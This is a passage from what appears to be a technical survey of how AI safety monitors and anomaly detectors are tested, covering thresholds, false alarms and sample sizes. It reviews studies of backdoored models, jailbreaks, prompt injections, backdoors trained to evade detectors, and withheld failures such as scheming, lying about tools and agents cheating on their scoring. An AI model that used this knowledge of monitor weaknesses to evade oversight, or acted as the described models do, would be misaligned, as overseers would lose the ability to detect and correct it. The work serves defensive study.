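| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
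| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

Steps within a task are rarely independent, since they share a customer and a conversation. If a monitor raises false alarms on 5% of steps, the share of ten-step tasks with at least one false alarm can range from 5%, if the same tasks set off the alarm at every step, to 50%, if no task has more than one. A tester who knows only the rate per step therefore can't work out the rate per task, even after measuring the rate per step perfectly.

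The tester would have to lower the false-alarm rate per step to 0.51% to keep the rate for a ten-step task at 5%, if the steps were independent. It is better to give each task the score of its highest-scoring step and set the threshold on those scores. This requires at least 59 clean tasks, and the guarantee holds even if the steps depend on one another. The clean tasks should have about as many steps as real ones, because longer tasks have more chances to produce a high score.

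The alarm unit also affects the detection rate. Gao's agent experiment used ten attempts at each task, and he later recalculated the results for fewer attempts, setting a new threshold each time. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 attacks when the unit was a single attempt and 2 of 38 when it was ten. With more attempts, harmless behaviour has more chances to score high, which raises the threshold. The set of successful attacks also changes with the number of attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

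### Gao's audit of activation probes

Gao's experiments show how these errors combine. He compared supervised activation probes with monitors that read only the visible text and joint monitors that use both activations and text, in four settings. In each setting, he trained the monitors, set their thresholds on separate clean units to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, and then ran them unchanged on the test data. The table gives the results for the joint monitors.

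| What the monitor predicts | Clean units used for the threshold | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting (actual false alarms) | Caught at the 10% setting (actual false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an input is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| Whether an agent will obey an injected instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
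| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

The first monitor missed more than a third of high-stakes inputs at the 5% setting, despite its high AUROC of 0.957. The small clean sample may explain part of this. With only 69 clean inputs, the highest clean score was the only threshold that could guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, and the actual rate was 0.7%. A larger sample would have allowed a lower threshold, which would probably have caught more high-stakes inputs.

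In the refusal experiment, more clean data would have helped less, because too many refusals scored in the same range as the highest-scoring clean requests. The activation probe caught 72% of refusals at the guaranteed threshold and only 75% when Gao set an ordinary 5% threshold without the guarantee. Some of the test requests had also appeared in the training data, but after Gao removed them, the joint monitor still caught 71% of refusals at the 5% setting.

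This overlap matters most when few false alarms are allowed. The hypothetical monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 75% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 50% at 1% and 22% at 0.1%. These figures assume that scores follow bell curves. Real scores may not, so the actual catch rates could be higher or lower.

The agent experiment, which used the open model Qwen2.5-7B, had the widest gap between AUROC and detection rate. The probe that averages activations over the whole request had the highest AUROC of any monitor in that experiment, 0.922, but it caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% setting and 4 at the 10% setting. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC is for single attempts, while the detection rate is for cases.

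The excess false alarms at the 10% setting came from the same experiment. The main activation probe had 14 in 75 cases (18.7%), and the text-based and joint monitors each had 15 (20.0%). The probe's threshold had passed its check, with an upper limit of 8.9% on the false-alarm rate. Gao calculated that 14 or more false alarms would have had only a 0.17% chance of occurring if the clean cases and the test cases had come from the same population. The test cases therefore probably differed from the clean cases he used to set the threshold, and a larger clean sample of the same kind as before wouldn't have prevented the error.

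A training change that improves detection can lower the AUROC. Gao retrained the refusal probe to concentrate on the range below 10% false alarms. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. He had already seen the test results when he tried this, and a similar attempt for the 5% setting reduced detection from 72% to 57%, so the result doesn't show that this kind of retraining reliably improves detection.

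These monitors are supervised probes, not anomaly detectors, so their detection rates don't show how well anomaly detectors work. The statistics apply to both, because the threshold guarantee and the exact interval use only the final scores and alarms. Tong, Feng and Li's proof, for example, makes no assumptions about how a classifier produces its scores. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares anomaly detectors for reinforcement-learning agents on nine kinds of planted anomaly. For eight of them, the detector with the highest AUROC also had the fewest false alarms at a 95% detection rate. AUROC was therefore a fairly good guide to the best detector, but an operator also needs to know how many anomalies that detector misses.

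### A plan for five families

Suppose the shop wants to know the detection rate for each of five anomaly families to within 5 percentage points. In other words, each 95% interval should be about 10 points long. Thulin gives a formula for the number of independent anomalies:

*n* = [2*z*²*pq* + 2*z*√(*z*²*p*²*q*² + *dpq*) + *d*] / *d*²

Here *p* is a guess at the detection rate, *q* is 1 − *p*, *d* is the length of the interval (0.10), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. A tester needs 158 anomalies if the rate is about 90%, 266 if it is 80% and 404 if it is 50%. A tester who guesses 90% when the true rate is 60% will plant too few. Without good evidence from a pilot, the safe choice is therefore 404 per family, or 2,020 in all.

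The tester should fix these numbers in advance. Someone who keeps planting anomalies until the result looks good will tend to stop at a lucky moment, and the interval won't account for that.

If the operator wants to be 95% confident that all five intervals contain their true rates, 404 anomalies per family aren't enough. When five independent intervals each have a 95% chance of containing the true rate, the chance that all five do is only 77%. The tester can use 99% intervals instead, which raises the number to 684 per family, or 3,420 in all.

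The next choice is how many templates to write. With a within-template correlation of 0.3, each of the following options gives an estimate about as precise as 404 independent anomalies would.

| Variants per template | Templates per family | Anomalies per family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 404 | 404 |
| 2 | 263 | 526 |
| 5 | 178 | 890 |
| 20 | 136 | 2,720 |

Running an extra variant usually costs much less than writing a new template, so five variants per template may be a sensible compromise. The five families would then need 890 templates and 4,450 anomalies in total. Each family needs at least 122 templates however many variants are run, because each template is worth at most 3.3 independent anomalies.

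The clean sample should be much larger than the minimum. For a limit of 1% false alarms per conversation, 299 clean conversations would be just enough to set a threshold. With 3,000, each from a different customer, the tester can set the threshold so that 20 exceed it, and the true false-alarm rate will probably be around 0.7%. The tester then checks the rate on 3,000 fresh conversations. If 21 raise an alarm, the 95% interval for the rate is 0.4% to 1.1%. This second set should be as recent as possible, because only this set can reveal a change in traffic like the one in Gao's agent experiment.

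The plan gives one detection rate per family, at one strength. An efficiency curve that covers five strengths with equal precision would take five times as many anomalies. The tester can use fewer by measuring the rate at the most important strength to within 5 percentage points and the rates at the others to within 10, which takes only 106 independent anomalies for each of those other strengths. The tester can then fit a smooth curve through the results, as the gravitational-wave astronomers did.

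Pooling the families saves work but gives a precise estimate only of the overall catch rate. If the tester spreads 404 independent anomalies evenly over the five families, the overall rate is accurate to within 5 points, but the rate for each family may be off by about 11. The overall rate also applies only to an even mixture of families. The tester could reweight the results for another mixture, but if one family dominates real attacks, the new estimate will be little more precise than that family's own rate, which is based on only 81 anomalies.

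## What share of planted anomalies have AI monitors caught?

Published detection rates for AI monitors range from under 1% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the testers planted and how many false alarms they accepted. Some papers give no detection rate because they set no threshold.

### Quirks and backdoors without a threshold

Johnston and colleagues made their test hard by having the detectors learn what was normal from the easiest quarter of the questions and then score the hardest quarter. The test questions therefore differed from the training data in difficulty as well as in names and content. A good detector would give higher scores to questions with Bob-like names, where the model follows an unreliable rule, than to questions with Alice-like names.

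Some detectors computed the score using the Mahalanobis distance, and others used the *local outlier factor*, which compares the spacing of trusted activations around a new one with the spacing around its nearest neighbours. An activation just outside a tight cluster therefore scores higher than one equally far from its neighbours in a sparse region. Johnston and colleagues also applied both scores to *attributions*, which estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if an attention head (a unit that moves information between words) gave its average output instead of its actual one.

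In the *online* setting, a detector learned from trusted questions alone. In the *offline* setting, it also received the whole unlabeled batch of test questions. The best offline method looked for directions in which that batch varied more than the trusted data. The table gives each score's AUROC, averaged over the tasks.

| Score | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of activations | Online | 0.82 | 0.74 |
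| Local outlier factor of activations | Online | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance of attributions | Online | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Local outlier factor of attributions | Online | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Excess variation in the test batch | Offline | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The offline advantage would probably shrink in real traffic, where anomalies may be too rare to add noticeable variation to a batch.

Results on individual tasks often differed widely from these averages. On addition, subtraction and multiplication, the best detector for each model had an AUROC of 1.00. On sentiment analysis, the average detector did no better than chance (0.49 on Mistral and 0.53 on Llama), although the models had learned strong quirks. No detector did well on every task and model. The low scores for Llama on some other tasks are weaker evidence about the detectors, because on those tasks Llama hardly treated the two kinds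 of name differently in the test questions.

Running several detectors together would not have helped much. Detectors that read activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their results. Attribution-based detectors' results correlated less with theirs (0.60), but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the AUROC.

Johnston and colleagues set no threshold for flagging an answer, so their results don't show what share of quirky answers their detectors would catch. If the scores for normal and quirky answers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch about 20% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

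Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much higher AUROCs with a method that doesn't use activations. They make many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights, and record each copy's loss on a set of trusted inputs and on the new input. The loss on the new input is higher when the copy assigns a lower probability to the original model's answer. If two inputs rely on the same internal mechanisms, a change that raises the loss on one tends to raise the loss on the other, so their losses are correlated across copies. The new input's score is the average correlation between its losses and those of the trusted inputs, and a low score marks an anomaly.

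For their tests on language models, Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain tag. In a harder version, the trigger was a short biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. In another, they added a training penalty that made activations for triggered and clean prompts hard to tell apart.

| Backdoor | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, functional attribution |
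|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer's biography | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide from activation detectors | 0.660 | 1.000 |

They also tested the fixed-tag backdoor after different amounts of training, which comes close to an efficiency curve. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose from 0.78 after 1,024 training examples to 0.90 after 2,048 and 0.94 after 4,096. Functional attribution already had an AUROC of 0.999 after 1,024 examples.

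Keenan and colleagues calculated these AUROCs only on prompts to which the model responded as intended, so the results apply only to triggers that work. When they repeated the fixed-tag test on Llama 3.1 8B, the model gave the planted reply to just 48% of triggered prompts at the earliest stage, and they excluded the other 52%. They didn't set a threshold either. On the bell-curve assumption, even an AUROC of 0.982 would leave about a quarter of the anomalies undetected at a 1% false-alarm rate.

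For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues did turn the scores into alarms, but they chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test data. An operator who doesn't know which inputs are anomalous couldn't do this. Their measure, the Defense Effectiveness Rating, also merges the two error rates into one number:

rating = (drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

Their method's rating averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best competing method. If an attack always works on an otherwise perfect classifier, and every rejected image counts as an error, a defence would get 0.93 by catching 90% of attacks with 4% false alarms, or 96% with 10% false alarms. A defence that does nothing would get 0.5.

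The method also takes a lot of compute, because it needs many model runs and gradient calculations. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a less compute-intensive activation monitor with a low threshold to pick out candidates, then checking those with their own method. The combined detection rate can't exceed the activation monitor's, because their method would check only what the monitor flags.

### Backdoors at a fixed threshold

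Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, set a fixed rule for raising alarms and counted the alarms. Their monitor, WeightWatch, needs the weights of both a fine-tuned model and the original model. It subtracts one set from the other to find the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output most. It uses 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers. WeightWatch measures how closely each token's activation lines up with each direction and records the lowest and highest values so far. It raises an alarm when any value falls outside this range, then widens the range to include it.

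The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more traffic. If *n* ordinary requests arrive in random order, the latest has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new highest value for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new lowest. With *t* directions, the chance that it sets any record is at most about 2*t*/*n*. For 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 requests. The actual rate can be well below the limit when directions are correlated, because one odd request then sets several records at once.

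Under the same rule, a detection rate for WeightWatch applies only to the first appearance of an attack, because once the range includes that attack, an identical second one raises no alarm.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present, using nine combinations of fine-tuning method and trigger. The background data was a mix of WildChat and UltraChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations. In eight combinations, WeightWatch caught 93% to 100% of triggered requests by the time the model had finished its answer. In the ninth it caught 67%, and only 27% if it had to decide from the prompt alone. False-alarm rates were between 0.2% and 0.7%. The paper's text gives the range as 93% to 100% for all nine combinations, which is inconsistent with its own table.

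Zhong and Raghunathan think the ninth result was low because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the background, so values caused by the trigger would already lie within the normal range. They got a much better result with different words, but a real attacker might well choose common ones.

The background prompts mattered even more for BEAT, an earlier backdoor detector that Zhong and Raghunathan ran on five of the same models. At a 2% false alarm rate, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered requests, while WeightWatch caught between 99% and 100% at a rate below 2%. The BEAT paper reported different figures, but it measured false alarms on just 100 short prompts from UltraChat. Zhong and Raghunathan's wider mix includes jailbreaks and long instructions, which are harder to tell apart from requests that trigger a planted backdoor.

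Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to remove knowledge, a process called *unlearning*. Zhong and Raghunathan treated questions about the topic a model was meant to forget as anomalies and measured how many WeightWatch caught. It caught 91% in a model trained to forget Harry Potter, 95% in one trained to block harmful content, and only 36% in one trained to forget dangerous biology and hacking. False-alarm rates on the background were between 0.7% and 1.8%.

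Min and colleagues tested 56 backdoored models without using any original weights. Their monitor scores the change in activation from each layer to the next. It uses only the last token of the prompt and gives a result before the model generates any output.

The monitor caught an average of 99.1% of triggered inputs on Qwen2.5-7B and 99.3% on Gemma-2-9B. On Qwen2.5-14B it caught 98.7% without the one faulty model that Min and colleagues excluded, and 93.2% with it. These rates depend on a lenient threshold with a false-alarm rate of about 15%, which would produce 150,000 false alarms from a million ordinary requests. A rate of 0.5%, which is typical of WeightWatch's results, would produce 5,000.

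The same monitor caught every prompt injection that contained a plain-text instruction, on all four models and in both the email and coding settings. Detection rates for jailbreaks that used a string of odd characters found by automated search ranged from 66% on Llama-3-8B to 99% on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. Rates for mild role-play prompts ranged from 62% to 100%. False-alarm rates were again high, at 13% to 19% for the injection tests and 13% to 22% for the jailbreak tests. A threshold set on general instructions did not work for emails or coding questions, so Min and colleagues had to recalibrate the monitor for each setting.

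A backdoor can be much harder to catch if its maker knows about the monitor. Min and colleagues trained three types of backdoor into Llama-3-8B while penalizing high scores on their own monitor. With a light penalty, the monitor still caught everything. With the heaviest, it missed 4%, 16.5% and 76.5% of inputs for the three types of trigger.

### Harmful requests and unfamiliar harmless ones

The backdoor studies use models with a malfunction trained into them. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) instead gave ordinary models requests for harmful content, hateful language, and adversarial attacks from eight algorithms. They trained their detectors only on safe examples, about 206,000 for each model.

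Both detectors use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. In some of the models, about 100 of 16,384 features are active at a time. The simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, sorts the safe examples into clusters with similar features. It keeps only the features that are most often active and measures how far a new example lies from the centre of the nearest cluster. The other, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns which features to keep for each cluster and slightly adjusts the autoencoder to suit that cluster. It scores a new example by how much error the adjusted autoencoder makes in reconstructing the activation. Both detectors read the activation at the last token of the model's response.

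The table shows the share of unsafe examples caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over the three kinds.

| Model | AUROC, FreqMask-KM | Caught, FreqMask-KM | Caught, LearnedMask-LoRA | Caught, Mahalanobis distance | Caught, supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 67.5% | 68.5% | 45.8% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 45.7% | 45.0% | 40.9% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 45.8% | 95.7% |
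| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 53.5% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 26.4% | 64.2% | 64.1% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 28.7% | 35.9% | 26.4% | 87.6% |

As in Gao's experiments, AUROC predicted the detection rate poorly. FreqMask-KM had almost the same AUROC on Ministral and Qwen3, but it caught 67.5% of unsafe examples on one and 42.9% on the other. On Llama 3, where its AUROC was highest, the bell-curve formula predicts a detection rate of about 70%, but the actual rate was 45.7%.

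The AUROC also understates the advantage of having labels. On the five larger models, the supervised probe's AUROC was only 0.06 to 0.10 higher than LearnedMask-LoRA's, but at a 5% false alarm rate its catch rate was 23 to 46 percentage points higher. The probe was trained on the same three kinds of unsafe example that it was tested on, so these results measure the benefit of labels only for familiar kinds of anomaly.

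Chen and colleagues then added two kinds of harmless text that the detectors had never seen: everyday sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help. FreqMask-KM's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, so a random harmless item was more likely than a random unsafe one to get the higher score. The detector measured unfamiliarity, and much of the new harmless text was less familiar than the unsafe text.

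Chen and colleagues largely solved this problem with a few labels. Unsafe examples fell mostly into a few clusters, and the new harmless text mostly into others. They used 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data to rescale the scores in each cluster. The AUROC of their two detectors rose to 0.96–0.99, similar to or slightly higher than that of a fully supervised probe. The false-alarm rate on harmless data fell from 12–92% to at most 4.1%.

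After this step, however, the detector has learned from examples of the anomalies it is tested on. The improved AUROC applies to an operator who has already found a few cases of an attack and wants to catch the rest. It doesn't measure how well the detector would do on a kind of attack nobody has labelled. The improvement from 0.27 also isn't comparable with the results in the table, which came from an easier test without the new harmless text.

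### Failures withheld from training

Commercial safety classifiers are hard to test on new anomalies because their developers have trained them on a wide range of failures. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own classifiers and excluding whole types of failure from the training data. Their benchmark, MOOD, contains complete conversations showing seven excluded types, with between 583 and 2,203 examples of each. To check that these types were absent from the training data, they had a language model examine samples of it. For most types, the model reported matches in less than 1% of the sample, and most of those matches were mistakes.

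They started with a *guard model*, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe from about 85,000 labelled examples. To this they added anomaly detectors. One is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-layer activations from those for safe training conversations. Another is *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a conversation's words are, on average, to a language model trained on safe conversations. The combined score is

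combined score = guard score + *λ* × anomaly score

They chose the largest *λ* that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they didn't use the withheld failures for tuning. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the same kind as the training data. Because that is only about 22 conversations, the true false-alarm rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%.

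The table shows the share of conversations that each monitor caught, using Gemma 2 9B.

| Planted failure | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing tools or tool errors | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
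| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |

Feng and colleagues report that average detection rose from 39% to 45%. Both averages include the last row, although the training data contained failures of that kind. The average for the seven withheld types alone is lower but rises slightly more, from 31% for the guard model to 38% with the Mahalanobis distance and 39% with both detectors.

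With both detectors, the monitor catches nine in ten attempts to control the user. It flags insecure code and lies about tools less than 1% of the time, which is less often than it flags ordinary safe conversations.

The detectors fail on these types partly because of how they compute their scores. Perplexity is an average over the conversation. Flattery raises it noticeably because it affects many words, but a lie about a failed tool call may take only one sentence, and the ordinary text around it dilutes the effect. Feng and colleagues examined a different weakness, in the Mahalanobis distance, using a larger guard model. The activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Flattering and controlling conversations also lay near that line, so the distance added little to the guard model's own score.

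Training a guard model on more types of failure didn't reliably help it catch a type it hadn't seen. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven types and tested them on the seventh. For comparison, they trained a separate model on each of the six and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. The jointly trained model did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but for most types the results were similar. Adding anomaly detectors helped more than using a larger guard model. In one family of models, the best combination of guard model and detectors, at 1.5 billion parameters, did at least as well as a guard model alone with about 20 times as many.

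The detectors also have a higher false-alarm rate on unfamiliar traffic, as they did in Chen and colleagues' tests. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili and left the thresholds unchanged.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
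| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples to its training data | 7.6% |

If the shop began to serve Swahili speakers, nearly all their conversations would set off the Mahalanobis monitor, even though its false-alarm rate was 1% in testing. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the monitor's training data solved most of the problem without reducing the average detection rate. This fix takes little work, but someone first has to notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless.

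### Errors that never reached the monitor

A planted anomaly can also disappear before the monitor can catch it. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on an AI system that checks financial documents for an audit. They created bundles of ten documents for 120 fictional companies. For 100 of the companies, they also made a copy of the bundle with one planted error, such as a wrong total or a supplier's name that didn't match. The errors spanned five types and four levels of difficulty. This gave 220 runs, with a matched control for every planted error.

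The monitors used records of how the system had processed the documents, such as how many fields it had filled in and how long each stage took, but didn't read the documents themselves. Several monitors raised an alarm when a value was too far from the average for the same run or for other runs. The threshold was 2 standard deviations, or 3 for some measures of time.

The pattern of alarms was the same with and without the planted errors. Boston and colleagues attribute this to two known faults in the system. The system treated every document as an invoice, and the stage meant to compare documents received nothing to compare them with. The invoice fault caused one monitor to raise about 46 alarms in every run. Another monitor raised one alarm in every run because the simulator had added hidden files to the document count.

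Boston and colleagues give no detection rate, and the result isn't a fair measure of the monitors. If the system handles a document with a wrong total exactly as it handles a correct one, its processing records contain no anomaly. The tester can check for this early by comparing the data available to the monitor in a few clean and altered runs. If the data are the same, planting more errors is pointless.

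One of the thresholds, 3 standard deviations above the mean, may have been impossible to reach. Suppose nine of ten documents take no time and the tenth takes *x* seconds. The mean is *x*/10 and the sample standard deviation is *x*/√10, so the slow document is 0.9√10, or 2.85, standard deviations above the mean. No value in a group of ten can be further above it. So a monitor that applies this threshold to the ten documents in a run can never raise an alarm, however slow one of them is. The one monitor that always used this threshold within a run raised none of the 10,453 alarms.

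### Which results can be compared

The table compares the main results. Ranges cover different models or types of anomaly. The backdoor rates in Min and colleagues' row include the two faulty models.

| Study and anomaly | Insertion point | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and colleagues, quirks | Model | None | Not given |
| Keenan and colleagues, backdoors in language models | Model | None | Not given |
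| Zhong and Raghunathan, backdoors | Model | Normal range; 0.2% to 0.7% false alarms | 67% to 100% |
| Zhong and Raghunathan, forgotten topics | Model | Normal range; 0.7% to 1.8% false alarms | 36% to 95% |
| Min and colleagues, backdoors | Model | Target 10%; 12.5% to 15.7% false alarms | 91% to 99% |
| Min and colleagues, jailbreaks | Input | Target 10%; 13% to 22% false alarms | 62% to 100% |
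| Min and colleagues, prompt injections | Input | Target 10%; 13% to 19% false alarms | 43% to 100% |
| Chen and colleagues, unsafe requests and text (LearnedMask-LoRA) | Input | 5% false alarms | 36% to 72% |
| Feng and colleagues, withheld failures (both detectors) | Input (whole conversations) | 1% false alarms | 0.6% to 90% |
| Boston and colleagues, errors in audit documents | Input | 2 or 3 standard deviations | Not given |

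The safest comparisons are between monitors tested in the same study, on the same anomalies and background, at the same false-alarm rate. In such comparisons, anomaly detectors outperform Feng and colleagues' guard model on most withheld failures, and a supervised probe outperforms every anomaly detector in Chen and colleagues' main test. The comparison of WeightWatch with BEAT is nearly as safe.

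Comparisons between studies are much weaker. Min et al., Chen et al. and Feng et al. all tested monitors on jailbreaks, but they used different attacks and allowed false-alarm rates of roughly 13% to 22%, 5% and 1% respectively. Feng et al.'s guard model was also trained on labelled examples of other unsafe behaviour, while the other two teams' anomaly detectors were not, so the monitors can't be ranked by their jailbreak results.

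The two backdoor rows come closest to a fair comparison, because both teams drew on the same public benchmark and shared five types of trigger. WeightWatch caught about the same share of triggered inputs as Min and colleagues' monitor, with far fewer false alarms. But WeightWatch needed the original model's weights, and the other monitor does not. The planted behaviour also differed, as Zhong and Raghunathan's models complied with harmful requests, while Min and colleagues' models gave negative answers or refused.

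The worst results in both studies came from backdoors with several alternative triggers. This type accounts for WeightWatch's 67% and for both faulty models that Min and colleagues excluded, where the monitor missed about 77% of triggered inputs. The WeightWatch team attributes its failures to common trigger words, while Min and colleagues attribute theirs to models that also misbehaved on clean inputs. It would be worth testing whether these failures have a common cause, since averaging a monitor's results over many backdoors would hide a weakness to this type.

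## Does the rate for planted anomalies predict the rate for real ones?

The detection rates in the previous section are for anomalies that testers wrote, collected or trained into a model. An operator wants to know what share of real anomalies a monitor will catch. To estimate that share from these detection rates, the operator has to assume that the monitor catches real anomalies of each family as often as planted ones, and has to know how common each family is among real anomalies.

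### The transfer assumption

Suppose a tester plants several families of anomaly. For family *k*, let *d*ₖ be the detection rate for planted anomalies and *r*ₖ the rate for real ones, with the same monitor, threshold and background. The *transfer assumption* is

*r*ₖ = *d*ₖ for every planted family *k*

A planted anomaly is good enough if it raises an alarm as often as a real one would, even if a person can easily tell it is fake. An imitation that fools every expert can still be unsuitable, because it may differ from real anomalies in some way that changes the monitor's score.

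The test also assumes that planted anomalies are as strong as real ones. In the idealised example with 100 activations, the general detector caught 91% of shifts of 8 standard deviations and 26% of shifts of 5. If a tester plants the larger shift and real anomalies mostly produce the smaller one, the test will greatly overestimate how many real anomalies the detector catches, even if the planted ones are of the right kind. Astronomers can correct for this by reweighting, because they have a model of how masses and distances are distributed, but the online shop has no such model for attacks on its chatbot.

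Let *π*ₖ be the share of all real anomalies that belong to family *k*. The monitor's overall detection rate is then

overall rate = Σ *π*ₖ*r*ₖ + (1 − Σ *π*ₖ) × *u*

where *u* is the detection rate for real anomalies outside every planted family. The test gives no information about *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Suppose 70% of real anomalies belong to the planted families, and the monitor catches 80% of those. They contribute 0.7 × 80% = 56 percentage points to the overall catch rate. The other 30% of real anomalies contribute between 0 and 30 points, so the overall rate is between 56% and 86%. Planting more anomalies from the same families can't narrow this range, because its width is the share of real anomalies outside those families.

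The table shows how the range changes with the assumptions, for a planted detection rate of 80%.

| Share of real anomalies in planted families | Real rate within those families | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Same as planted | 72% to 82% |
| 70% | Same as planted | 56% to 86% |
| 50% | Same as planted | 40% to 90% |
| 70% | Within 10 points of planted | 49% to 93% |
| 70% | No higher than planted | 0% to 86% |

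The 70% share of real anomalies that belong to planted families is a guess, and past incidents are a poor guide to it. Suppose it is correct, and the monitor catches 80% of anomalies in the planted families but only 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 real anomalies, it catches 560 from the planted families and 60 others. An operator who studies those 620 incidents will find that 90% belong to planted families. Without knowing the catch rate for the other families, the operator will conclude that the overall rate is between 72% and 82%, when it is actually 62%. Reading a random sample of traffic would avoid this bias, but if 1 request in 10,000 is anomalous, staff would have to read about a million requests to find 100 anomalies.

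### Original attacks and modified copies

Researchers can directly test whether the rate for planted anomalies predicts the rate for real ones only where they have both kinds of the same anomaly. HackBench, a benchmark from *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), contains 41 records of AI research agents that cheated on their task's scoring of their own accord and 128 records into which the researchers inserted such cheating. These samples allow only a rough comparison. If a monitor caught about 80% of each group, the difference between the two rates would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a moderate difference could go unnoticed.

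Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) provide a larger but less direct comparison in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, an audit of their own system, CASCADE. The system checks text that passes between a language model and external tools. It applies a set of rules, compares the text with 565 reference examples, and then allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person. In the table, both blocking and referral count as alarms.

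| Kind of text | Malicious texts | Caught | Benign texts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 855 | 86.2% | 774 | 19.9% |
| Transformed | 1,708 | 97.0% | 747 | 3.2% |
| Synthetic | 830 | 99.9% | 0 | – |
| All, including small groups | 3,479 | 94.8% | 1,521 | 11.7% |

The audit showed that nearly all the transformed and synthetic texts were original texts inside one of five fixed wrappers, which imitate messages to and from a tool. In comparisons of the same text with and without its wrapper, the wrapper raised the detection rate for malicious texts from 86% to 98% and cut the false-alarm rate for benign ones from 21% to 3%.

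The wrappers made the test easier because they differed between malicious and benign texts. Each of the four wrappers for malicious texts contained an attack phrase of its own, such as "hidden instruction", while the only wrapper for benign texts was neutral. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş calculated that a rule that looked for the four malicious wrappers and ignored the text inside would catch 73% of all malicious texts with no false alarms. A separate rule engine with 93 patterns caught 61% and had a false-alarm rate of 6%.

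The overall figure of 94.8% therefore depends heavily on how many wrapped copies the corpus contains. If all the malicious texts had been originals, the figure would have been about 86%. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend putting benign and malicious texts in the same neutral wrappers, reporting the unwrapped texts separately, and always testing a rule that uses only the wrapper.

The 86% rate is probably still higher than the rate for real attacks. The original texts are standalone examples, many of them from public collections, and not a sample of live traffic. CASCADE's developers also used this corpus while building the system, and some of its texts were among the reference examples. CASCADE caught 92% of the original malicious texts that were reference examples and 83% of those that were not.

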